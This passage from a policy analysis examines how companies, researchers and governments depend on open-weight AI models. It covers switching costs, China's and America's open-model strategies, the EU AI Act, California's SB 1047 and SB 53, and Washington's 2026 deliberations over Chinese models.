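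All three companies were answering questions about Chinese models, so their answers are limited evidence about dependence on open models in general. DoorDash says it could switch almost immediately, but the replacement might be an American open model such as Nvidia's Nemotron. The committees concluded that American developers had yet to match the Chinese combination of price, performance and flexibility, and noted that the highest-ranked American open model stood tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones. A company that could manage with that model may have more trouble doing without open models altogether.

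### What it takes to replace a model

The gap between six months and "almost immediately" makes sense once one looks at the work involved. Suppose a company has fine-tuned an open model to summarise customer calls, as Airbnb has, and must now move to another model. It has five jobs to do:

1. Find the training data. The examples that taught the old model can teach a new one, and they are often the most valuable part of the investment. If the company did not keep them, or had to delete customer records for privacy reasons, its staff must collect or write new ones.
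2. Retrain. Engineers fine-tune the new model on those examples. Settings that suited the old model may not suit its replacement, so this can take several attempts. If the replacement is closed, the company can fine-tune it only if the developer offers that as a service.
3. Evaluate. Software can check that each summary has the right format, but a person may have to read it to notice that it omits a promised refund. This is often the slowest job, and a bank or hospital may also need formal approval.
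4. Rewrite the prompts and the surrounding software. Engineers will have written instructions around the old model's habits, and other programs may expect its output in a particular form. The more programs use that output, the more of them the company has to test again.
5. Serve the new model. It may need more memory or respond more slowly, and a closed model comes with a bill for every token.

The first four jobs are mostly one-off costs, while serving costs recur for as long as the product exists. If the company wrote 250,000 summaries a day of 200 tokens each, it would generate 50 million tokens a day. At the price Fortune gives for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, this output would cost about $16,000 a year. It would cost about $80,000 at the $4.40 per million tokens that the Chinese company Z.ai charges for GLM-5.2, and about $900,000 at the price of Anthropic's Fable. Processing the calls as input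 would cost extra. It would make little sense to use Fable to summarise phone calls, so the recurring cost of leaving depends on the price of the cheapest model that does the job well enough, which may be far lower than that of the best closed model.

Many uses involve no fine-tuning. The company's software sends a prompt and receives a reply, and because many hosts accept requests in the same format, an engineer can sometimes switch models by editing a name and an address in a settings file. OpenRouter's business is to offer many developers' models through one such interface. The company should still test its prompts on the new model, but a few days of trials may be enough if the task is drafting code that an engineer will review. DoorDash's chief technology officer has said the company gives Moonshot's Kimi "lower-level work" in coding, which is the kind of task that is easy to move to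 another model.

Companies have been switching models freely. The Wire China (2025) reported that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya had moved a company's work from Amazon's Bedrock service to Kimi. In June 2026 the startup Lindy switched from Anthropic to DeepSeek. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, halved its AI spending by moving more of its employees to Kimi and GLM. All three moved to Chinese open models, and the same interfaces would let them move back. Coinbase depends on open models for its savings, so a restriction would affect it much like a price rise, roughly doubling what it pays for the same amount of AI.

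A common interface does not make a closed model any more suitable for a company that must keep its data in-house.

### Researchers

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) provides the best count of research use. Dunivin searched 21 million full-text papers for the names of language models, then used trained classifiers to separate papers that used a model from those that only mentioned one, and to remove statements about using ChatGPT to polish the text. That left 157,446 papers, published between January 2023 and June 2026, in which a model was a research instrument or the object of study.

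Open models are a standard part of research on AI. Of some 45,000 papers from the first half of 2026 that used one or more families of models, about 72 percent used at least one open-weight family. The share was 44.0 percent among papers that used a single family and 87.2 percent among those that used several, usually to compare them. The classifier that identified use was right about 89 percent of the time in tests, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

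Far fewer than 72 percent of these papers are likely to have needed the weights. A study that compares how well ten models answer exam questions needs only their answers, which it can get through a hosted service. Other studies are impossible without the weights:

- Interpretability researchers trace the calculations inside a model, which they cannot see through an ordinary programming interface.
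- Anyone studying how easily fine-tuning removes safety training needs a model to fine-tune, and needs to control how the training is done.
- Researchers who want others to be able to repeat their work exactly need a fixed copy of the model, because a closed developer can change or retire its own.
- Some medical and social research uses confidential records that must stay on the institution's computers.

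Dunivin's categories do not separate these kinds of study, so we can't tell from them how many papers depend on weights. Many researchers seem to choose open models for other reasons. Researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of using an open-weight model. The whole difference came from Chinese models, which were used in 37.1 percent of papers from Chinese institutions in 2026, compared with 9.2 percent of papers with no visible link to China. Papers from Chinese institutions used other open models less often, at 15.0 percent compared with 18.5 percent. Dunivin concludes that the growth does not reflect a general turn towards open science, and points to cost, access, performance and language. A researcher who picked Qwen because it was cheap and good at Chinese could use a closed model with the same qualities.

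Whether older open models would suffice depends on the study. A researcher repeating an earlier experiment needs only the old weights, and someone developing a new interpretability method can often start on an older model too. Many researchers still use older models. A category that includes many academic and earlier open models appeared in half of the multi-family papers in 2026. But researchers also switch to newer ones. Meta's Llama fell from 58.7 percent of multi-family papers in 2024 to 41.3 percent in 2026, while Qwen rose to 62.1 percent.

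Older weights don't help researchers study behaviours that appear only in more capable models, such as a model recognising that it is being tested. A capability threshold would most affect safety researchers outside the large companies, because it would keep closed the models they most want to examine.

### Where dependence runs deepest

The companies with the most to lose are those that sell a modified open model as their own. Besides Anysphere, these include Harvey, a legal AI company that trained its first in-house model from Moonshot's Kimi K3, and Thomson Reuters, which built one on Qwen at a reported cost of $40 million, according to *China’s Open, Application-Focused AI Framework Is Winning Over Global Enterprises*, an opinion article in Yicai Global. Thomson Reuters told Reuters, the news agency it owns, that it had "substantially retrained" the model and runs it entirely on its own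 infrastructure.

Switching from Qwen to another base model would cost Thomson Reuters less than the $40 million, because it could reuse the training data and tests that experts helped produce. It would still have to repeat the training and check again that the result was accurate enough to sell. That expense would be manageable for a company of its size, but it might put a small startup out of business.

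These companies may have to rebuild anyway. Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, and Moonshot has since published K3. To keep up with its rivals, Anysphere will probably need to move to a newer base before long, and most of that work is the same whoever developed the new base. A company that rebuilds regularly depends less on any one model than its investment suggests. It needs a steady supply of good new open models, which a release restriction would cut off. Companies that sell tools for customising open models also depend on that supply. One example is Thinking Machines Lab, whose tool launched with eight Qwen models on offer.

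That supply is uncertain even without a new law. Stanford HAI said in December 2025 that it was unclear whether Chinese developers' ways of making money from open models would last. The House Homeland Security Committee says that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company that keeps its training data and tests a second base model to guard against these risks would also find a later restriction easier to adapt to.

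## Why do governments build national strategies on open models?

Companies mostly choose open models because they are cheap and easy to adapt, but governments have further reasons. China wants Chinese models to spread through its industries and become a standard abroad, while the United States wants developers to build on American models. Smaller countries want AI that no foreign supplier can switch off. Any restriction on open releases would have to come from governments, and a government with such a policy would set back its own goals by imposing one.

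### China

China made its main commitment to open models in August 2025, when its cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to bring AI into almost every part of the economy. *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) calls for open-source projects and tools with international influence, supports communities where developers share models and data, and encourages universities to give students credit for contributing. The State Council wants AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to pass 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Open models help with these targets because any factory can adapt them without paying a licence fee. A later plan for manufacturing, the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (translated by CSET), sets the goal of a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem.

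The local governments of Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have also invested millions in open-source AI, according to Luong (2026) in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. By Luong's count, the number of Chinese open models rose from 32 to 337 between 2022 and 2025, while the number of American ones rose from 213 to 622. The timing fits the policy but does not prove that the policy caused the growth, because Chinese developers also had commercial reasons to publish their models.

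China's support for open models comes partly from an older effort to rely less on foreign companies. In the early 2000s, its government funded Red Flag Linux, an operating system meant to replace Microsoft Windows, and it has backed open-source software ever since. American limits on chip exports added another motive, because developers who are short of computing power gain from sharing their work. Luong leaves open whether China prefers openness or has adapted to necessity. A government that chose openness out of necessity might drop it once it had enough chips.

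The paper's title refers to two feedback loops. In the software loop, a developer publishes a model, others improve or specialise it and publish the result, and the next developer starts from something better. For example, ByteDance fine-tuned one of Alibaba's small models to caption videos, and the result was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025. In the manufacturing loop, cheap open models let manufacturers put AI on production lines, which generate data that nobody could collect from the internet, and that data makes the models better.

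Luong's evidence for the software loop is good, because anyone can count the derivative models. Her claim about the factory loop is closer to a forecast. Her main example is a plant in Guangdong where AI inspection cut equipment repair rates by 20 percent and saved about $140,000 a year. This shows that the technology is useful, but not that the data gives China a lasting lead. She also reports that Chinese data is fragmented and that American models drew 93 percent of visits to the leading American and Chinese chatbot sites in August 2025. If China has gained less from openness than its download figures suggest, it would also lose less by abandoning it.

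How much a restriction harmed China would depend on which models it covered. If Beijing stopped the open release of only the most capable models, Chinese developers could no longer build freely on each other's best work, and China would lose some influence abroad. The restriction would have little effect on factories. Luong argues that small, specialised models do most industrial work, and these would stay below any plausible danger threshold. A factory that needed a larger model could rent it from a Chinese host.

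China's AI start-ups would lose more. Webster (2026) explains in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that open releases bring them attention, investors and staff. They also have too few chips to serve large numbers of users while training the next model, so they benefit when other companies host their models. Until recently the developers earned nothing from that hosting. Now Moonshot and Alibaba are asking outside hosts for a share of their revenue, and some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. If these arrangements last, the developers will have income that depends directly on publishing weights, which will give them more reason to resist a release restriction. They will also know which large companies host their models, which would help a government that wanted to regulate hosting.

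### The United States

American policy moved from NTIA's cautious monitoring in 2024 to active support for open models a year later. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research. It leaves the decision to publish with the developer and asks the government to create a supportive environment. According to Luong, it also proposes national marketplaces for computing power to help those who cannot get time on the large companies' chips. In August 2025, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, to build fully open models for scientific research.

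Worry about dependence on China motivates the policy. Luong warns that American researchers and companies increasingly rely on Chinese base models, which creates a long-term dependency on technology with built-in censorship and possible security flaws. She found no coordinated American response as of March 2026, although OpenAI and Nvidia had published new open models.

A bill that advanced in Congress in September 2026 would promote the adoption of American open models and publicise the risks of using Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The bill responds to dependence on Chinese open models by encouraging more reliance on open models. This makes sense because an American open model is a closer substitute for Qwen than a closed model is.

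If this succeeds, a ban on Chinese models will become more practical because companies will have a good domestic alternative. But limiting the release of dangerous open models will become politically harder, because it would hurt American developers the government has encouraged and American users who switched to their models at its request. It would also look like giving the market back to China. Officials who have described open models as a contest between the two countries would have to explain why the United States should stop competing while Chinese companies continue.

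Promoting domestic models also benefits regulators. The American government cannot order Moonshot to test a model before publishing it, but Congress could pass a law requiring Nvidia to. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work if they act at the right chokepoints. The more American companies rely on models made in the United States, the more of their supply comes from developers that American law can reach before publication. Promoting domestic models therefore makes a release restriction politically harder to impose, but more effective if the government does impose it.

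### The sovereignty argument

For countries without a leading AI company, the main argument for open models is control. A foreign supplier or its government can cut off a ministry's access to a closed model, but nobody can cut off a model whose weights the ministry has downloaded and runs on its own computers.

In June 2026, the American government ordered that foreign nationals should have no access to Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report. Washington lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards. Until then, every foreign organisation that had built on Fable was without it because of a decision its own government had no part in. An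 organisation running an open model on its own machines would have been unaffected.

The argument is strong for weights that a country already has. It is weaker for the next model, which the foreign developer may decide not to publish, and it does not cover the chips needed to run either. In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on AI technology, and many users of Chinese models feared the supply would end. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), judged that Beijing was not cutting off the supply but was making clear that it could. She thought losing the models could be even more devastating for start-ups and research institutions abroad than for the Chinese AI industry, though this warning applies only to those counting on the next model.

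Several governments have therefore backed models of their own:

- Switzerland: The federal universities ETH Zurich and EPFL, with the national supercomputing centre, published Apertus in September 2025. They released the weights under a permissive licence along with the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data, so that others can check how they built it. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading open models.
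- South Korea: The science ministry chose five teams in August 2025 to build national models, gave them chips and data, and expected them to publish the results. It set a target of at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. In January 2026 it dropped Naver Cloud, one of the country's strongest AI companies, after a dispute over Naver's use of a component from Alibaba's Qwen.
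- United Arab Emirates: The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre funded by the government of Abu Dhabi, has published the Falcon models since 2023. The licence for its 180-billion-parameter version let companies use the model commercially but required separate permission to sell hosted access to it.
- France: The state investment bank Bpifrance has invested in Mistral, and the armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement with the company in December 2025 to use its models on infrastructure that France controls. Mistral publishes many of its models and keeps others closed.

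Some of these countries would lose much more than others from a release restriction. Apertus is well below the frontier, so a rule that covered only the most dangerous models would probably never apply to it. South Korea's programme aims to build models that match the world's best and then publish them. If models that capable became too dangerous to publish, the programme could not meet both aims.

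The French case points to a gap in the sovereignty argument. The armed forces need a copy of the weights that nobody can take away, and Mistral can supply one under contract without giving it to anyone else. Sovereignty in this sense requires having the weights, but they do not have to be public. A government could therefore forbid the release of a dangerous model and still let hospitals, ministries and allied states run it on their own machines.

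Such contracts would work better for France than for most countries because France has a domestic developer and money to spend. A poorer state may have little to offer a foreign company in return for the company's most valuable asset, and the company's government might forbid the deal. Poorer states can use published weights without anyone's permission, so they would lose independence if releases were restricted. Any international agreement to restrict open models would have to offer them something in exchange, such as guaranteed access.

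South Korea's dispute with Naver also shows that governments disagree about what counts as independence. A downloaded Qwen component would keep working whatever Alibaba or Beijing did, so using one was acceptable under the usual sovereignty argument. But the ministry wanted models built by Korean teams. On that stricter view, foreign open models are a stopgap, and a country should also want the skill to train new models itself.

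### Could a sponsor still say no?

A government that has promoted open models may find it awkward to restrict them, because its officials would have to reverse their own policy and the companies it supported would object. France, for instance, argued for lighter rules on general-purpose models while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. But governments that fund open models have means of control that other governments lack. A ministry that pays for training can make safety tests a condition of the grant, and a public institute can withhold its next model without waiting for a new law.

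China is the best test because its government has promoted open models more than any other and has the most power over its developers. Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by law or other means. He infers that officials did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

At a roundtable in May 2026, Chinese legal experts proposed a tiered system of limits on AI. Developers would only have to file a notice for basic open-source tools, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay private or within China. Over the following weeks, the Ministry of Commerce held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to sources in a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Two of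 the sources said the talks covered open models as well as closed ones, and that any limits might apply only to future models.

The October proposal was milder. In Announcement No. 48, China's commerce and science ministries (2026) proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including some large models and agents, to the country's list of banned and restricted technology exports. They excluded anything already in the public domain through open-source release or academic publication. While the ministries consider public comments, exporters must register before transferring a listed technology abroad or licensing it to foreign users.

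The ministry promised almost no delay for new open releases. Its spokesperson said that companies publishing AI technology as open source would get automatic licences, so they could in effect export as soon as they filed (Xie and Huang, 2026, reporting for the state news agency Xinhua). A few technologies face an outright ban, including AI that generates and mutates malicious code. A week later, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and could continue with open releases and overseas licensing (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). The account added that the rules would ban the export of models trained on what China classes as "core data".

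The Chinese draft resembles the release restriction that many "safe now, dangerous later" proposals call for, because it grandfathers published weights and makes developers get permission for new ones. It also resembles the weak law that the dependence argument predicts, because its exemption for open source covers most of what worries people about open source. In answers published by the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), the spokesperson said that the ministries had listened to the main companies before drafting it. The public record does not show whether the companies talked officials out of a stricter law or officials decided that current models are not dangerous enough to justify one.

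Even a permissive licensing system makes later restriction easier. Once developers are used to filing before each release, the ministry could stop a dangerous model by withdrawing automatic approval for models of that kind, without creating an agency or persuading a legislature. The American government has no comparable procedure for open models, so it would have to build one when opposition was strongest.

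Beijing would also face less opposition than Washington, because many of the users who depend on Chinese open models are outside China. Airbnb, for example, can lobby Congress but has little influence over China's Ministry of Commerce. Chinese companies could still get restricted models from domestic hosts, and foreign customers could use Chinese developers' online services. The ministry says that installing a restricted model on computers abroad counts as exporting it, but selling access through an API or app does not. A Chinese developer with enough chips might prefer this arrangement, since users who now pay nothing would become customers, and those customers would depend on a service that Beijing could cut off.

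A government that can stop releases this easily still needs a reason to do it. Webster doubts that fear of domestic dissent will be that reason, because China already monitors its internet closely and a leading model needs expensive hardware. He thinks a cyberattack or a demonstration that a model can help make a pathogen is more likely to change officials' minds. Even then, they might decide that filtering dangerous material out of the training data or training models to refuse was enough for China. Other countries might disagree, since users of an open model can remove its refusals.

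Chinese experts have also told Webster that Beijing can wait. China's best open models are about six months behind the leading American ones, so Americans should encounter any new danger first, and Chinese officials would have time to block the next release. This is NTIA's 2024 plan with the United States providing China's early warning, and it has the same weaknesses. It also depends on American companies disclosing the danger promptly and on Chinese officials being willing to block a release by one of the country's most admired companies. The first two companies reported to have gone through the new system both got approval.

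## What did supporters of open models win in the lawmaking of 2023 to 2025?

According to the dependence argument, restricting open models will get harder as more people rely on them, so early attempts should have been fairly easy. The European Union and California both tried between 2023 and 2025 and met strong resistance. The EU kept binding duties for the most capable open models. California's legislature passed a bill that could have blocked a dangerous release, but the governor vetoed it, and the law he signed a year later mostly requires disclosure.

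### The EU AI Act

By autumn 2023, the European Parliament and the member states were negotiating what the AI Act should require of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build products on. On 9 November, at a technical committee of the Council, which represents the governments, Germany, France and Italy suddenly turned against plans to regulate these models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss, according to *AI Act at risk* (2023) by the law firm Taylor Wessing. The firm attributes the reversal to pressure from national AI companies, particularly Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

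The three governments then issued a joint paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead, according to Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters report. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reports that breaking the codes would initially have carried no penalties.

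This was a developers' campaign. The joint paper covered both open and closed foundation models. Mistral published its first model in September 2023, so hardly anyone could have depended on its models by November. Some companies were already building on Meta's Llama, but no users appear in Taylor Wessing's account of the pressure.

The governments did not get their main demand, because the final Act imposes legal duties on developers of general-purpose models. But the Act still gives codes a role. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that developers can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice.

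Open models also got their own exemptions. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the developer of an open model need not draw up technical documentation or supply information to companies that build the model into their products. To qualify, the developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute it, and must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) stresses that the exemption is narrow because it removes only these two duties. Developers of open models must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

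The Act does not define "open-source", which Orrick thinks gives the Commission some flexibility. The new Chinese licences that require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms may not qualify for the exemption. But the exemption only saves developers paperwork and doesn't determine whether they may publish a model.

The exemption also does not cover models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission's *Recital 104* explains that an open licence is not a sufficient reason to excuse such a model from the Act's obligations. According to Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act* (2024), its developer has extra duties to test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

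None of these duties forbids publishing weights, but the developer has to reduce the risks first. If fine-tuning would remove every safeguard, the developer might have no lawful way to release the weights. The EU therefore has something close to the release rule that many people who hold the "safe now, dangerous later" position want, though this depends on how strictly the Commission interprets "reduce".

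The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. As adopted, the Act lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026, so a company that publishes a new systemic-risk model late that year risks a fine. It temporarily grandfathers models that were on the market before August 2025 by giving them until August 2027 to comply.

### How California rewrote SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill rested almost entirely on the idea that current models were safe but later ones could be dangerous. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about ten times as many as the most advanced models of the time had used, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The bill therefore would not have taken away any model that people were already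 using.

Open-model developers objected mainly to two requirements in the April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). Before training a covered model, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of it, "including all copies and derivative models". Before releasing the model, the developer also had to prevent people from using it or any derivative of it to cause catastrophic harm.

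CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, told legislators that these requirements would impede open source, because a developer cannot shut down or supervise a model on someone else's computer. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* argued that if Meta had to vouch for versions that someone else had fine-tuned to remove refusals, the only way to comply might be to keep the weights private.

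Wiener replied in May with *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024). He had met many people from the open-source community, he wrote, and was considering changes to the bill's definitions. He insisted that the shutdown duty had never applied to models after their release. The legislature then rewrote both clauses several times over the summer:

| Version | What the developer must be able to shut down | Who answers for a fine-tuned version |
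|---|---|---|
| April | All copies and derivatives in "a person's" possession or control | The original developer, however much someone else has changed the model |
| Early June | Copies that the original developer or a computing-cluster operator holds, but not copies released under a standard open licence | The original developer, unless the fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the original computing power |
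| Mid-June | The model, and derivatives that the developer controls | Whoever fine-tunes with at least 3 × 10^25 operations; otherwise the original developer |
| August (final) | Only models and derivatives that the developer controls | As in mid-June, but the fine-tuning must also cost more than $10 million |

The shutdown change was partly a clarification. The April text referred to computers in the possession of "a person", which could be read as anybody. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that the June wording only stated what the bill had always meant. Still, the wording changed because the open-source community complained. The Assembly committee called the clause a "source of constant consternation" for them and promised that the models they downloaded would contain no "immutable kill switch".

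The fine-tuning threshold was a real concession, though mainly to people who modify models. Writing for one of the bill's sponsors, Calvin explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no obligations, and that no agency could lower that figure. This would have protected nearly every company customising an open model in 2024.

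The threshold did much less for the company that published the original model. The Assembly committee pointed out in June that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens can change a model's behaviour, whereas GPT-4 was reportedly trained on 13 trillion. Removing a model's refusals would therefore cost far less than the threshold, and the original developer would remain responsible for the result. The August amendments softened that responsibility by requiring developers to take "reasonable care" and making them answer only for harm that their own model had caused or materially enabled.

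Others besides supporters of open models also shaped these amendments. The August changes also dropped a planned regulatory agency, removed the threat of perjury charges and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener adopted several of Anthropic's suggestions, after which the company became more supportive.

The final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* kept the most important clause for open models, which forbade a developer to make a covered model publicly available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The rule applied to open and closed models alike, but it would have been harder to satisfy for an open one. The bill also required developers to consider, before shutting a model down, whether doing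 so could disrupt critical infrastructure, which shows that the legislature had begun to plan for dependence on models that did not exist yet.

### Who opposed the bill

Most of the organised opposition came from developers, investors and trade associations. Meta and Google wrote to lawmakers opposing the bill, as did the start-up incubator Y Combinator with more than 130 founders, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. Fortune reported that Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and OpenAI had registered lobbyists working on it. OpenAI's leading models were closed, so it was not defending its own freedom to publish weights.

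The Assembly committee's June list of registered opponents has 19 names, nearly all of them associations. They include chambers of commerce and technology groups, but also the California Fuels and Convenience Alliance and the Flasher Barricade Association, which probably joined as part of a general business coalition. No company on the list is known for building its products on open models. Some small AI companies, such as Elicit, registered in support.

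Academics and non-profit groups had a different stake. Fortune (2024) named the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, the Google Brain founder Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, among the critics. Mozilla, Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI complained of vague definitions and computing thresholds that would soon be obsolete, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. These organisations publish, host or study open models, so they had more to lose than most, but they were not typical users either.

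Users' dependence came up in the debate. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, opponents said that companies such as Meta might close their models to reduce their liability, leaving start-ups that could not afford to train their own "with nothing". Meta itself warned, in a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses". As a supplier, Meta was using its customers' dependence to defend its own freedom to publish, much as Olson's theory would suggest.

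The start-ups' fear counts as dependence on the supply of new models, because they would have kept the Llama models they already had and the bill threatened only much larger ones. It is unknown how many of the start-ups needed those larger successors.

The amendments changed few opponents' minds. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024) still called the bill "fundamentally flawed" after the August changes. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the bill had improved but objected to its basic design. An earlier letter from the committee's Democrats had argued for monitoring open models instead of restricting them, as NTIA had just recommended. It also warned that companies might stop releasing models in California, citing Meta's decision to withhold an advanced model from Europe.

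That earlier letter shows how people can use the "safe now, dangerous later" position to block the law it requires. SB 1047 left existing models alone and set conditions in advance for more powerful ones. Its opponents answered that existing models were not dangerous enough to justify restrictions. This was true, but it was not a reason to reject conditions on later models.

### The governor's reasons

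Both chambers passed the final bill in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) does not mention open models. Newsom objected mainly that the bill chose which models to regulate by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so regulating only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied the same strict standards whether or not a model was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on empirical evidence.

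Newsom denied that he wanted to wait for a catastrophe, and he accepted that California might have to act without Congress. Read literally, his first objection is an argument for a broader law that would also cover small models, many of which are open. He may have had reasons he did not state, and the lobbying may well have influenced him. He opened his message by praising an industry that had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in his state. But nothing in the message suggests that he worried about companies losing open models they relied on.

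### What SB 53 requires

Wiener tried again in 2025, and Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The new law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), is much weaker. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but does not include a shutdown requirement or a power to block releases. Developers above the threshold must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks.

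The law has no exemption for open models. Its definition of "deploy" includes letting other people modify and copy a model, so publishing weights triggers the same reports as launching a closed service. But two other requirements are lighter for open-model developers. The framework's security measures cover only "unreleased" weights. Incident reporting is also easier in practice, because developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, and they may never discover one that happens on someone else's machine.

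One provision could restrict releases indirectly. A large developer must comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If Meta published a model that its framework ruled out, it would break the law. But Meta can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The fine is also small compared with SB 1047's, which could have reached $10 million for a first violation that caused harm, if the model had used $100 million of training compute.

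Opponents of SB 53 won further cuts before it passed. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reports that the bill's authors dropped independent audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. None of these changes concerns open models. The remaining opponents were business groups such as the Chamber of Progress, while Anthropic supported the bill. With no release restriction left to fight, open-model developers had little reason to campaign as they had in 2024.

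SB 53 also explicitly defers action on some possible risks. The legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". From 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, after consulting groups that include the open-source community. The legislature would still have to pass a new law to add any restrictions.

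### Did resistance come before dependence?

In both the EU and California, resistance to restrictions came before dependence on open models. France took up Mistral's cause soon after the company began publishing models, and SB 1047 would not have taken away any existing model. Developers and investors were protecting future business, and they would have had the same motive if nobody had yet built anything on open models. This weakens the claim that waiting creates the opposition. A government that acts early still has to defeat well-funded companies, and if a later restriction fails, dependence may not be the reason.

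The early opponents were strong enough to change the bills but did not control the legislatures. The EU kept its requirements for systemic-risk models despite objections from its three largest countries. California's Senate passed an early version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, and the final bill failed only because the governor vetoed it. Waiting could therefore still do harm. The opposition came so close to losing that even a modest number of users who depend on open models could make a difference if they joined its side in a later dispute.

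Users who depend on open models would also have a better argument against restricting them. In 2024, Meta could say that start-ups relied on open models, but few companies said publicly how a restriction would hurt them. By 2026, DoorDash could give Congress an estimate of how long it would take to replace its models.

Neither case involved many users with working products at stake, so these cases do not show how much difference that would make. The American dispute of 2026 is a better test, since the reported ban would have applied to models that companies were already running.

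## What happened when Washington considered restrictions in 2026?

In July 2026 the Trump administration considered measures against Chinese open models that American companies were already running. By late November it had not limited private companies' use of them, but it had ordered civilian agencies to remove one developer's products, tightened chip controls, and begun discussing whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Meanwhile, a large industry campaign had defended open models, so the episode is a test of whether dependence can block a restriction.

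### From Kimi K3 to the White House framework

In April 2026, two House committees began investigating the spread of cheap Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). On 16 July, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. The release reportedly rattled investors and prompted talk in Washington of a crackdown (Shepard, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, 2026).

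On 20 July, Axios reported that officials had explored several ways to discourage the use of Chinese models. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises the report, lists regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings. In 2025 the Commerce Department had also examined putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. The article describes a listing as a way to block American access to the laboratories' technology, but it probably would not do so. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, is already on the list, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, and American companies such as Coinbase still use GLM.

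It is hard to tell how close the administration came to a ban, because its officials disagreed in public. AsiaOne reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could sanction Chinese companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, championed open models. Some press reports described a ban on business use, while others described milder measures.

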